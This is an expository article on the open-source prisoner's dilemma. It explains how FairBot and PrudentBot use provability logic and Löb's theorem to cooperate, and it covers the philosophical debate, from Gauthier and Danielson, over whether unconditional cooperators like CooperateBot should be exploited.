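# PrudentBot and the exploitation of unconditional cooperators in the open-source prisoner's dilemma

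## The game and the tools: programs that read each other and prove things

In the open-source prisoner's dilemma, two computer programs read each other's source code, and then each chooses once whether to cooperate or defect. Game theorists took up the game in the 1980s as a model of one-off dealings between players who can see each other's reasoning. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) presented PrudentBot, which defects against programs that always cooperate but cooperates with itself and with FairBot, a simpler and more generous program from the same paper. Whether a program can exploit unconditional cooperators without losing the cooperation of other programs depends on what the programs can prove about each other.

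### The one-shot game and the exchange of code

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, set the payoffs as follows.

| Player's move | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 2 | 0 |
| Defect (D) | 3 | 1 |

A result such as (D,C) lists the first-named program's move first, so here the first program gets 3 and the second gets 0.

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the opponent does. If both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Howard also set out Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument for cooperating, which holds that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so the only real choice is between 2 each and 1 each. Howard thought this "clearly an unusual argument" and, rather than debate it, replaced the people with programs. The idea of letting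 the players inspect each other came from Ken Binmore, who had suggested games between players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program or a formula) written on their foreheads.

The case for defection is less simple once the programs exchange code, because the opponent's move may depend on which program a player chooses. D still earns the extra point against a fixed move.

The two simplest programs ignore their opponent's source code. CooperateBot, the standard unconditional cooperator, cooperates with every opponent, and DefectBot defects against every opponent. When they play each other, CooperateBot gets 0 and DefectBot gets 3.

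A program can try to predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. But if program A begins by running program B on A's own code, and B begins in the same way, then A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither reaches a move. Howard considered a program that limits the simulation. It runs N steps of its opponent, copies the opponent's move if one appears, and otherwise defects. Two copies of that program both defect, because a simulation takes at least as long as the computation it imitates, so each copy reaches its limit before it sees the other's move. A larger N allows a program to forecast opponents that a smaller N cannot, but Howard saw no end to this, because for any program there is another that can forecast its moves.

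### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Preston McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004 (*Program Equilibrium*) each came up with a program that compares source code instead of simulating its opponent. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot.

A standard trick lets a program compare its opponent's text with its own full text. Howard's English version consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks whether the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and then repeats it inside quotation marks. An appendix to the paper gives a version in BASIC.

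Two CliqueBots get 2 points each. If one player submits any other program, the CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Howard imagines a tournament of five self-recognising programs and five DefectBots, in which each program plays every other once. Each DefectBot scores 9 points and each self-recognising program scores 13.

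CliqueBot is also unexploitable, a term that Barasz and colleagues defined precisely. A program X is unexploitable if there is no program Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. An unexploitable program therefore never receives the payoff of 0. A program exploits an opponent when it defects while the opponent cooperates, which earns it 3. DefectBot and CliqueBot are both unexploitable and both exploit CooperateBot, whereas FairBot is unexploitable but cooperates with CooperateBot. Arbital's *Modal combat* lists safety from exploitation and success at exploiting others as separate aims, alongside a third, cooperation with as many willing opponents as possible.

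CliqueBot does badly on that third aim. Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces in one line produce a new type, which cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that, by the same test, Howard's BASIC program and McAfee's formula from the theory of computation would have defected against each other, although they express the same idea.

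Howard suggested a partial fix in which a program compares only the subroutine that plays the prisoner's dilemma, so that two otherwise different programs could still recognise each other. Another partial fix is to give the program a list of acceptable opponents. Both require the two programmers to have anticipated each other, and Howard left open the "genuine problem" of how to cooperate more widely without becoming exploitable.

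### Proofs in place of simulation

A program can determine its opponent's move without running the opponent if it can find a proof of what the move will be. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal system for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode programs and proofs, "X cooperates with Y" and "PA proves A" are both statements of arithmetic. "PA proves A" is written □A (read "box A"). The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and ¬ means "not". So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

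A search through all possible proofs might never end. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat programs as formulas of arithmetic, and LaVictoire and colleagues describe programs that consult an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given statement has a proof. Both groups note that versions with limited searches exist.

PA cannot prove its own consistency, and this limit affects nearly everything that follows. Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "PA does not prove G". If PA proved G, it would also prove that it proves G, because proofs can be checked step by step, and it would thereby refute G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that if PA is consistent, then G. If PA also proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do.

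PA therefore cannot prove that a search for a proof will fail. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so "PA does not prove A" implies that PA is consistent. For example, PA can easily prove that DefectBot defects, but it cannot prove that there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To do so, PA would have to prove that it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

The remedy is to add the missing assumption as an axiom. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent (¬□□⊥), and each later theory adds the consistency of the one before it. PA+1 does prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation. Barasz and colleagues call this distinction "essential", and PrudentBot relies on it when testing how its opponent plays against DefectBot.

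The other tool is Löb's theorem, which M. H. Löb published in 1955. If PA proves □A → A ("if A is provable, then A"), then PA also proves A. PA therefore proves □A → A only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because □A → A only expresses trust in PA's own proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. The theorem implies that such sentences are provable.

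Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □A → A. Then PA with ¬A added as an axiom proves ¬□A, which means that PA does not prove A. If PA does not prove A, adding ¬A causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. Gödel's theorem applies to the enlarged system too, so that system must be inconsistent. Therefore PA proves A.

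For the game, the use of Löb's theorem lies in the Löbian circle. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B "the second program cooperates with the first", and suppose that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does. The derivation in Barasz and colleagues runs as follows:

1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A, because the programs work that way.
2. So PA proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
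3. PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then □A and □B both hold, since a proof of the pair contains a proof of each half.
4. From lines 2 and 3, PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B hold.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate. The five lines don't require the programs to have identical source code or even use the same programming language, so added spaces don't prevent cooperation.

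### The level table

A mechanical method gives the same answers with less work than deriving every match this way. It uses levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and every statement is either true or false at each level. The contradiction ⊥ is false at every level. "Not", "and" and "if … then" work as usual within a level. The boxed statement □A is true at level n when A is true at every level below n.

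Level 0 has nothing below it, so □A holds there for every A. This level represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. □⊥ therefore holds at level 0, but it fails at every higher level because ⊥ is false at level 0. □□⊥ also holds at level 0, and it holds at level 1 because □⊥ holds at level 0. It fails at level 2 and above because □⊥ is false at level 1.

| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up |
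|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |

The last row illustrates Gödel's result, since "PA proves that PA is consistent" holds only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Provability Logic* make the general point that any claim that PA proves some other proof does not exist can hold only at an end-point, which is level 0 in the table.

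The table also shows which sentences each system proves. If a sentence contains only ⊥, boxes and the ordinary connectives, PA+k proves it exactly when it holds at every level from k up. PA itself is the case k = 0, so it proves only what holds at all levels. Level 0 doesn't matter for PA+1, which therefore proves ¬□⊥, and levels 0 and 1 don't matter for PA+2, which therefore proves ¬□□⊥. The lower levels don't matter because the strongest axiom PA+k adds to PA, a "not" followed by k boxes and ⊥, is false at exactly the levels below k, so any conditional with that axiom as its first half holds automatically there. A theorem about GL, the logic of the box, links such tables to actual proofs in PA. *A primer on provability logic* summarises the theorem: GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical reading of it.

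A program's actual move is the value its row settles on as the levels rise. Every row settles. Once A fails at some level, □A is false at every higher level, so a boxed statement can change value at most once. A finite combination of boxed statements can therefore change value only finitely many times, as *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out. The settled value is the correct one because PA, PA+1, PA+2 and the rest are all consistent, and each of these facts rules out one more level from the bottom.

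*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares such structures to layers of quotation: reality, then a player's picture of the opponent, then the opponent's picture of the player within that picture.

### Modal agents and rank

The table works for programs whose moves depend only on what is provable about their opponents' moves. Barasz and colleagues call these modal agents. For a modal agent X there is a fixed formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z,

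X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(Z cooperates with X, Z cooperates with Y₁, …, Z cooperates with Yₙ).

Every statement about Z's moves must appear inside a box. This keeps the definition from being circular, because the value of a boxed statement at one level depends only on lower levels. One can therefore fill in the table from the bottom up, even when two programs refer to each other.

A modal agent can test its opponent only against agents of lower rank than its own. An agent of rank 0 therefore has an empty list of test agents and considers only what its opponent does against the agent itself. An agent of rank 1 may also consider what the opponent does against agents of rank 0. CooperateBot and DefectBot have rank 0, since their formulas are always true and always false, respectively. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it tests its opponent against DefectBot. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because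 a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they always make the same moves, while CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with different spacing.

We can illustrate how to compute a match with a small rank-0 agent, the contrarian, which cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Against CooperateBot, the opponent's cooperation is true at every level, so its boxed form is too, and the contrarian defects at every level. Against DefectBot, the opponent's cooperation is ⊥, so the contrarian's move is given by ¬□⊥. When the contrarian plays a copy of itself, both defect at level 0, where everything is provable. Because they defect there, the boxed statement that the opponent cooperates is false from level 1 up, so both cooperate at those levels.

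| Contrarian's opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D | D | D | (D,C) |
| DefectBot | D | C | C | (C,D) |
| A copy of itself | D | C | C | (C,C) |

So the contrarian exploits CooperateBot, but DefectBot exploits the contrarian. PA+1 can prove that the contrarian will cooperate with DefectBot, but PA cannot, because the row begins with a defection at level 0. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that works out what two modal agents do against each other, and Barasz and colleagues used it to check the results in their paper.

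## FairBot against CooperateBot: a point given away

FairBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If X(Y) stands for "X cooperates with Y", its formula is

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FairBot looks only for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects if there is none. It considers only the opponent's move against FairBot itself, so it has rank 0.

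The idea comes from Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it. Slepnev (2010) posed two puzzles in *AI cooperation in practice*. In the first, a program checks every proof up to an enormous length, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. In the second, two programs A and B know each other's source code, and each returns 1 if it finds a proof that A and B return the same value. After four days of studying the logic, Slepnev thought he could show that the first program returns 1 and that the two programs in the second puzzle cooperate. The condition in the second puzzle looks different from FairBot's but produces the same program.

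### Three matches

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that PA proves only true statements. When FairBot cooperates with X, PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so X does cooperate.

The match between FairBot and an exact copy repeats Slepnev's first puzzle. Let A be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The formula becomes A ↔ □A, so PA proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem PA proves A. Some of Slepnev's readers expected the program to return 0, because to return 1 it would first have to determine whether it returns 1, and so on without end. A proof search avoids this regress because checking a proof about a program doesn't require running the program.

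Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it might seem that they could equally well both defect, since neither would then have a proof of the other's cooperation. Barasz and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to FairBot's rule, which requires a proof to cooperate and defects only by default. If we reverse the rule, so that a program defects when it can prove that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates, two copies defect by Löb's theorem.

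Two FairBots with different source code cooperate through the Löbian circle, even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that uses PA+1 and another that uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, which is enough to prove mutual cooperation.

Against DefectBot, the statement that the opponent cooperates is ⊥, so FairBot cooperates exactly when □⊥ holds. FairBot therefore cooperates at level 0 and defects from level 1 up. This means PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot.

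Against CooperateBot, the proof is immediate. CooperateBot's code returns C for every input, so PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot cooperates.

| FairBot's opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up | Result | FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | C | C | C | (C,C) | 2 |
| DefectBot | C | D | D | (D,D) | 1 |
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | (C,C) | 2 |

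FairBot could have gotten 3 points from CooperateBot by defecting. Barasz and colleagues say it "wastes utility" by cooperating, although whether a program ought to take the extra point is disputed.

FairBot's moves are the same in the first and last rows, but the two opponents cooperate for different reasons. The other FairBot cooperates because it can prove that the first one does, and it would defect against a program that provably defected, while CooperateBot cooperates regardless. FairBot can't distinguish the two cases because its formula depends only on whether the opponent's cooperation is provable, not on what the opponent would do if FairBot defected. Barasz and colleagues later prove that every rank-0 modal agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

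### "Cooperate if we make the same move"

An obvious repair is to put the program's own move into the condition, as Slepnev's second puzzle does. He meant it as a formal version of a strategy that Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed, which is to cooperate if and only if I expect that you will cooperate if and only if I do. Let P be "the program cooperates with its opponent" and Q "the opponent cooperates with the program". The formula is then

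P ↔ □(P ↔ Q).

This program cooperates with CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot makes the same move whatever the program does. Q is always true against CooperateBot, so "P ↔ Q" is equivalent to P, and the whole formula becomes P ↔ □P. This is the sentence from the first puzzle, and by Löb's theorem the program cooperates. The two moves match only because the program cooperates, which it does because it can prove that they match.

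The program in fact plays like FairBot against every opponent, which takes two steps to show:

1. Suppose that P holds. Then PA proves P ↔ Q. When PA proves something, it also proves that it does so, and here that gives it a proof of P. From P and P ↔ Q, PA proves Q. So P → □Q.
2. Suppose instead that PA proves Q. Then it proves P ↔ Q exactly when it proves P, so P ↔ □P. PA can follow this reasoning itself, which means that it proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The program therefore cooperates. So □Q → P.

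Together these give P ↔ □Q, which is FairBot's formula.

Removing the box doesn't help. The formula would then be P ↔ (P ↔ Q), and a commenter on Slepnev's post recalled proposing this rule and having someone refute it with an opponent that always defects. Q is false against that opponent, so the program would have to cooperate exactly when it doesn't. In general, the two Ps cancel and the formula is equivalent to Q, so the rule constrains the opponent's move but not the program's.

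The repair fails because "if and only if" is material here, which means the statement is true whenever its two halves are both true or both false, even if they are unrelated. A program that cooperates whenever it can prove "my opponent will cooperate if and only if I do" can prove this against CooperateBot, and it loses a point by cooperating. This is a puzzle for decision theory because the rule seems obviously right.

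The rule sounds right because we read it as a claim that the opponent would cooperate if I cooperated and would defect if I defected. The second half is false of CooperateBot, which cooperates even if I defect. To use that reading, a program would need a formal account of what would follow from a move that it provably does not make. Claims about what would follow from such a move are called logical counterfactuals, and it is hard to say what makes one true, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a statement that can be refuted.

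### Payor's condition

James Payor proposed another condition that refers to the program's own choice. In his model, an agent chooses to do something if it can prove that the outcome will be good if it does. Andrew Critch applied the idea to cooperation in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). For a program facing a single opponent, the condition is

P ↔ □(□P → Q).

The program cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates if the program's own cooperation is provable.

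When the opponent is a copy, Q is the same as P, and both cooperate. A conditional is true whenever its second half is true, so P implies □P → P. If PA proves P, it therefore also proves □P → P, which makes P true by the program's definition. This establishes □P → P using only steps available to PA, so PA proves it too. The program finds this proof and cooperates. The argument never uses Löb's theorem. For cooperation in groups, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* reports that this approach takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

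*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, posted in March 2026, named this program the Payorian FairBot and recommended it over the original, which it called Löbian. The proof that two Payorian FairBots won't defect against each other looks only two layers deep into each player's model of the other, compared with four layers for the original.

As the post warns, the "if" in Payor's condition is also a material conditional. CooperateBot's cooperation makes □P → Q true whether or not □P holds, so the Payorian FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot too. The post's author later commented that they had not thought to try the match against DefectBot. When they did, they were surprised that they had to assume PA's consistency to prove that the program defects. The same proof for the original FairBot also needs this assumption. A July 2026 follow-up is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just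 the original FairBot*.

A forum post from the same year, *Is there only one FairBot*, gives a quick way to check such equivalences. In both Slepnev's formula and Payor's, every P on the right-hand side lies inside a box. There is then only one way to fill in the level table, and any two solutions for P are provably equivalent. So it is enough to substitute □Q for P and see whether the result is a theorem. Payor's condition becomes

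□Q ↔ □(□□Q → Q).

If PA proves Q, it also proves □□Q → Q. Conversely, suppose PA proves □□Q → Q. PA also proves □Q → □□Q, so it proves □Q → Q, and therefore Q by Löb's theorem. Payor's condition therefore makes self-cooperation easier to prove without changing the program's move against any opponent.

### Is there only one FairBot?

The post arrives at the same program three times, then raises the question of whether every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself is FairBot. A commenter who worked on the question with the AI model Claude answered that this is true if no box is nested inside another. Without nested boxes, an agent's formula can combine only □Q, □¬Q and □⊥, and the commenter found that the unexploitable agents of this kind reduce to four.

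The level table shows why there are four. All three boxed statements are true at level 0, so the agent has one fixed move there against everyone. At higher levels, □⊥ is false, and □Q and □¬Q cannot both be true. At those levels, an unexploitable agent must defect whenever □Q is false. If it cooperated when □¬Q holds, DefectBot would exploit it. If it cooperated when neither □Q nor □¬Q holds, it would lose to an opponent that cooperates at level 0 and defects at every other level. The only two open choices are the move at level 0 and the move at higher levels when □Q is true.

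| Cooperates exactly when | Move at level 0 | Move at higher levels if □Q | Result against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ (DefectBot) | D | D | (D,D) |
| □⊥ | C | D | (D,D) |
| □Q and ¬□⊥ | D | C | (D,D) |
| □Q (FairBot) | C | C | (C,C) |

The third agent is FairBot with the extra requirement that PA be consistent. PA is consistent, but the requirement still makes the agent defect at level 0, which represents an inconsistent PA. When two copies meet, □Q is therefore false from level 1 up, so both defect at every level. FairBot cooperates with itself only because it cooperates at level 0.

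FairBot is no longer unique once formulas can have boxes inside boxes. An agent that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation is also unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but it is not equivalent to FairBot.

A different kind of proof search has so far also led back to FairBot's behaviour. In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 2026), the pseudonymous transhumanist_atom_understander objected that modal agents defect merely because they fail to find a proof, and proposed searching for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time and acting on whichever is found first. Vivek Hebbar, on hearing the idea, suspected that it would reproduce the same bots.

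The first attempt showed that he was right. The program cooperates if it first finds a proof that the opponent's cooperation is provable. It defects if it first finds a proof of its own cooperation, but that never happens if PA is consistent. It cooperates with itself and with CooperateBot, and it searches forever against DefectBot.

*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (December 2026) describes a second version, which the same writer found by brute force with a program that decides statements about which proof comes first. This version keeps the condition for cooperating but defects if it first finds a proof that the opponent's defection has an earlier proof than its own. It now stops and defects against DefectBot, and it still cooperates with itself. It also cooperates with CooperateBot because, like FairBot, it bases cooperation only on whether the opponent's cooperation is provable.

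## The cold virus and the falling rock: should an unconditional cooperator be exploited?

FairBot gives up a point against CooperateBot, but some readers might count that in its favour, since CooperateBot harms nobody. Barasz and colleagues raise this objection and reply that people are too easily tempted to think of programs as people. They add that many real situations have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma against CooperateBot, and that people defect in them without hesitation.

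### The virus and the rock

Their example is a person with a common cold who must decide whether to go out. The person would rather stay at home and infect nobody. The virus also has a "choice". It could mutate and make the person so ill that they have to go to hospital, where the virus would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak. Cold viruses are very unlikely to do this.

Going out helps the virus to spread, so it counts as cooperating with the virus, and staying at home counts as defecting. The virus cooperates by staying mild. The usual four payoffs fit the story, with the person's payoff first in each cell:

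| | Virus stays mild | Virus mutates |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes out | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Person stays at home | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The person does better by staying home in either column, because their friends stay well. The virus does better by mutating in either row, because the hospital gives it an extra chance to spread. But the virus stays mild whatever the person does, which makes it a CooperateBot. Anyone who thinks a CooperateBot deserves cooperation would therefore have to accept that the person should go out and infect their friends in return for the virus staying mild.

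Barasz and colleagues call the example "artificial and obviously facetious, but not entirely spurious". They add in a footnote that for most of human history, and in most of the world today, a virus that makes its host sicker has had fewer chances to spread. This weakens the example a little, because a real cold virus then gives up nothing by staying mild, and its payoffs are not those of a prisoner's dilemma. The advice to the person is the same either way, because the virus's mildness doesn't depend on whether the person goes out.

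Agents in the real world aren't labelled. Things on every scale from viruses to governments show signs of pursuing goals, and almost any of them could count as a CooperateBot in some prisoner's dilemma if we take a broad enough view of what it might have done instead. Even a rock on a hillside could count, because it could have fallen on a passing walker and did not, but few people would say that the walker owes it a concession.

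### A game with one player

A rock, like any other natural process that doesn't predict what people will do, behaves the same way whatever they choose. CooperateBot and DefectBot are constant too, so only the program playing against them has a decision to make. Defecting earns it 3 points instead of 2 against CooperateBot, and 1 instead of 0 against DefectBot. A program that takes 2 points when it could have 3 has failed at a problem with no other decision-maker, so the difficulty of predicting one doesn't excuse the failure.

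This argument shows which move is better against CooperateBot, but it doesn't fully settle which program to submit, because every opponent can read the code that deals with CooperateBot. Nobody treats a walker differently for ignoring a rock, but a programmer can write an opponent that defects against any program that exploits CooperateBot. A program that gains a point by exploiting CooperateBot may then lose a point against that opponent.

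The argument also requires the opponent's move to be constant. Barasz and colleagues accept that if a virus were intelligent enough to predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, one might negotiate with it. Such a virus would no longer be a CooperateBot, since its mildness would depend on its prediction of the host's behaviour.

### Binmore's bridge expert

Binmore argued more generally in 1987, in a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents." He was criticising theories in which a player assumes that everyone else reasons the same way. He compared such a player to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that the play was "correct" and would have won if the opponents had played "correctly" too.

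The bridge comparison fits Rapoport's argument for cooperation better than it fits FairBot. Rapoport's player relies on the opponent being equally rational and gets 0 if the opponent defects. FairBot does not make this assumption and never gets 0. In addition, one side's gain in bridge is the other's loss, so an expert who fails to exploit a mistake falls behind. FairBot and CooperateBot both get 2 when they meet, so FairBot does not fall behind, although it could have scored more by defecting.

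Binmore's principle also goes further than PrudentBot's designers wanted, because he rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational against any opponent. Defending PrudentBot with his remark means accepting that bad play deserves exploitation but denying that all cooperation is bad play. That requires a way to distinguish cooperators that would respond to defection from those that would not.

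### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Moral philosophers were already arguing about this distinction in the 1980s. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive a reason for moral behaviour from self-interest alone. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argued that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who share that disposition, because this brings the highest utility one can in practice get from dealing with others, and that it is then rational to act on it. Gauthier called someone with this disposition a constrained maximizer, as opposed to a straightforward maximizer, who always takes the largest immediate gain.

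The argument depends on people being able to recognise each other's dispositions at least some of the time. Elder (1993), in a review essay about this line of work, sets out Gauthier's calculation for someone who meets only conditional cooperators. Let q be the probability that a straightforward maximizer manages to exploit one of them, and r the probability that two cooperators recognise each other and cooperate. With the payoffs used here, and 1 point whenever neither of these things happens, the expected scores are:

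- straightforward maximizer: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q
- constrained maximizer: 2r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + r

So a player does better as a constrained maximizer than as a straightforward maximizer when r is more than twice q. If the players can read each other perfectly, as in the open-source game, r is 1 and q is 0, and the constrained maximizer gets 2 points while the straightforward maximizer gets 1.

This calculation includes no unconditional cooperators. The constrained maximizer gains by cooperating because the others would otherwise refuse to cooperate. That gives it no reason to cooperate with someone who would never refuse, but Gauthier's constrained maximizer does so anyway.

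### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

Peter Danielson accepted most of Gauthier's project but objected to this part. His *Artificial Morality* (1992) proposes a different rule, which he called reciprocal cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes it as cooperating only with an opponent who would return cooperation and would also answer defection with defection. A constrained maximizer requires only that the opponent would return cooperation.

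Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, illustrates the difference with two merchants. The constrained maximizer always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the buyer bargains for it.

The difference is easiest to see if the opponent moves second and can respond to the first move. There are then only four kinds of opponent.

| Opponent | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator |
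|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | cooperates, gets 2 | defects, gets 3 |
| Always defects | defects, gets 1 | defects, gets 1 |
| Copies the first move | cooperates, gets 2 | cooperates, gets 2 |
| Does the opposite of the first move | defects, gets 3 | defects, gets 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator gets the highest available score in every row. The constrained maximizer does so in every row except the one against the opponent that always cooperates. Gauthier's rule also permits some exploitation, because a player following it defects against an opponent that cooperates only with defectors, as the last row shows.

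Neither rule is easy to turn into a program when both players move at once. Each requires the program to predict how its opponent would respond, and an opponent following the same rule has to predict the first program's response in turn. Danielson wrote his players in the programming language Prolog and let them read and execute each other. In that setting, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, two programs can loop forever without making a move, and it isn't clear that either rule as stated would produce a move against its own copy.

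Danielson responded by building approximations of the two rules, and these approximations do cooperate with their own copies. This only partly solves the problem, because the approximate constrained maximizer still cannot reach a move against some opponents. Modal agents don't have this difficulty when they play each other, because every match between two of them has a definite result in the level table.

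In Danielson's matches, the approximate reciprocal cooperator did as well as the approximate constrained maximizer against itself, against the constrained maximizer and against an unconditional defector. Against an unconditional cooperator, it got 3 points, while the constrained maximizer got 2.

The "if and only if" in Slepnev's formula failed to capture the second half of Danielson's rule, that the opponent would defect if you did. Danielson's programs try to establish this by working out how the opponent would respond to them. PrudentBot uses the opponent's play against DefectBot as a substitute.

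### The rabbits and the foxes

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster", and Danielson devoted a chapter to the charge. According to Philipps, Danielson defended the reciprocal cooperator on moral grounds, by asking what kind of society each rule would produce, rather than claiming that only rationality was at issue.

Constrained maximizers cooperate with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Straightforward maximizers exploit unconditional cooperators, so constrained maximizers indirectly support straightforward maximizers by supporting those they exploit. If reciprocal cooperators replace the constrained maximizers, they push out both the unconditional cooperators and their exploiters. Similarly, DefectBot benefits from exploiting CooperateBot, so a program that cooperates with CooperateBot indirectly helps DefectBot.

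Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will have nothing to eat, an example credited to Gauthier. Philipps then replaces the animals with people, so that the rule becomes to eliminate careless people so that profiteers lose their income, or to get rid of asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. Philipps argues that these versions make it plain that the attempt to deduce morality from rationality has failed.

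Philipps finds the same form of argument in Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century defence of usury. Bentham held that usurers benefit a society because they shake people out of sluggishness, like pikes among carp. Philipps compares such reasoning to a theodicy, an attempt to justify evil as a means to good, but nonetheless takes Danielson's work seriously because people use arguments of this form in law and politics.

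Danielson's argument has a gap even if we leave morality aside. When a reciprocal cooperator exploits CooperateBot, CooperateBot gets 0, just as it does against DefectBot, but DefectBot still gets 3 points from every CooperateBot it meets. Exploitation hurts DefectBot only if low scores reduce the number of CooperateBots in later rounds. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a single match, and whether it works over many rounds depends on the population.

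Another version of the argument relies on incentives and needs no later rounds. Nigel Howard (not the Howard of the 1988 paper) studied games in which one player chooses among the four responses in the table above and the other chooses a rule for dealing with each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one of the equilibria he found pairs the copying response with what Danielson later called reciprocal cooperation. Both players get 2, and neither can do better by switching alone.

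If the first player switches from copying to unconditional cooperation, its score falls from 2 to 0 against a reciprocal cooperator but stays at 2 against a constrained maximizer. Exploiting unconditional cooperators therefore gives an opponent a reason to be a conditional cooperator, which DefectBot cannot exploit, whereas sparing them gives no such reason.

But the incentive works only if somebody chose the cooperator's program and could have chosen another. The cold virus and the rock cannot learn that they would do better by cooperating less. The incentive argument therefore applies to people who choose programs with the results in mind, while the one-player argument is most convincing when there is nobody on the other side.

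### Distrust and simplicity

Exploitation may harm the exploiter if others can observe it. Kuipers (2022) warns that a badly formulated game-theory model can do unusual harm if following it means deliberately exploiting the vulnerability of cooperative partners and violating their trust. When many people use such models, trust declines, people cooperate less, and society becomes less able to deal with threats such as climate change.

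This mechanism requires observers who change their behaviour because of how someone treated a third party. People often do that, but a program does it only if its programmer included a test for it. FairBot has no such test, so a program that exploits CooperateBot can still get 2 points from FairBot as long as PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. Distrust lowers the exploiter's score once someone enters a program that acts on it, and such programs exist. With the payoffs used here, a program loses 1 point for each partner it loses in mutual cooperation, the same amount it gains by exploiting one CooperateBot.

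Another argument for sparing CooperateBot is that doing so can make a program quick to run and easy to predict. One such program runs its opponent's code against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. CooperateBot doesn't simulate anybody, so this can't start an endless regress. The program cooperates with CooperateBot, and for that reason it also cooperates with its own copies. It gives up a point whenever it meets CooperateBot, but in return it needs only one short prediction per match.

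That could be a good trade if players lost points for using computing time. But in the game as Barasz and colleagues define it, players lose nothing by searching for proofs, and FairBot cooperates with a complicated program as readily as with a simple one if it can prove that the program cooperates. The rule that saves computing time is also exploitable, because it would cooperate with an opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against everyone else. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot without having that weakness, but it needs a proof search.

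### Payoffs and morals

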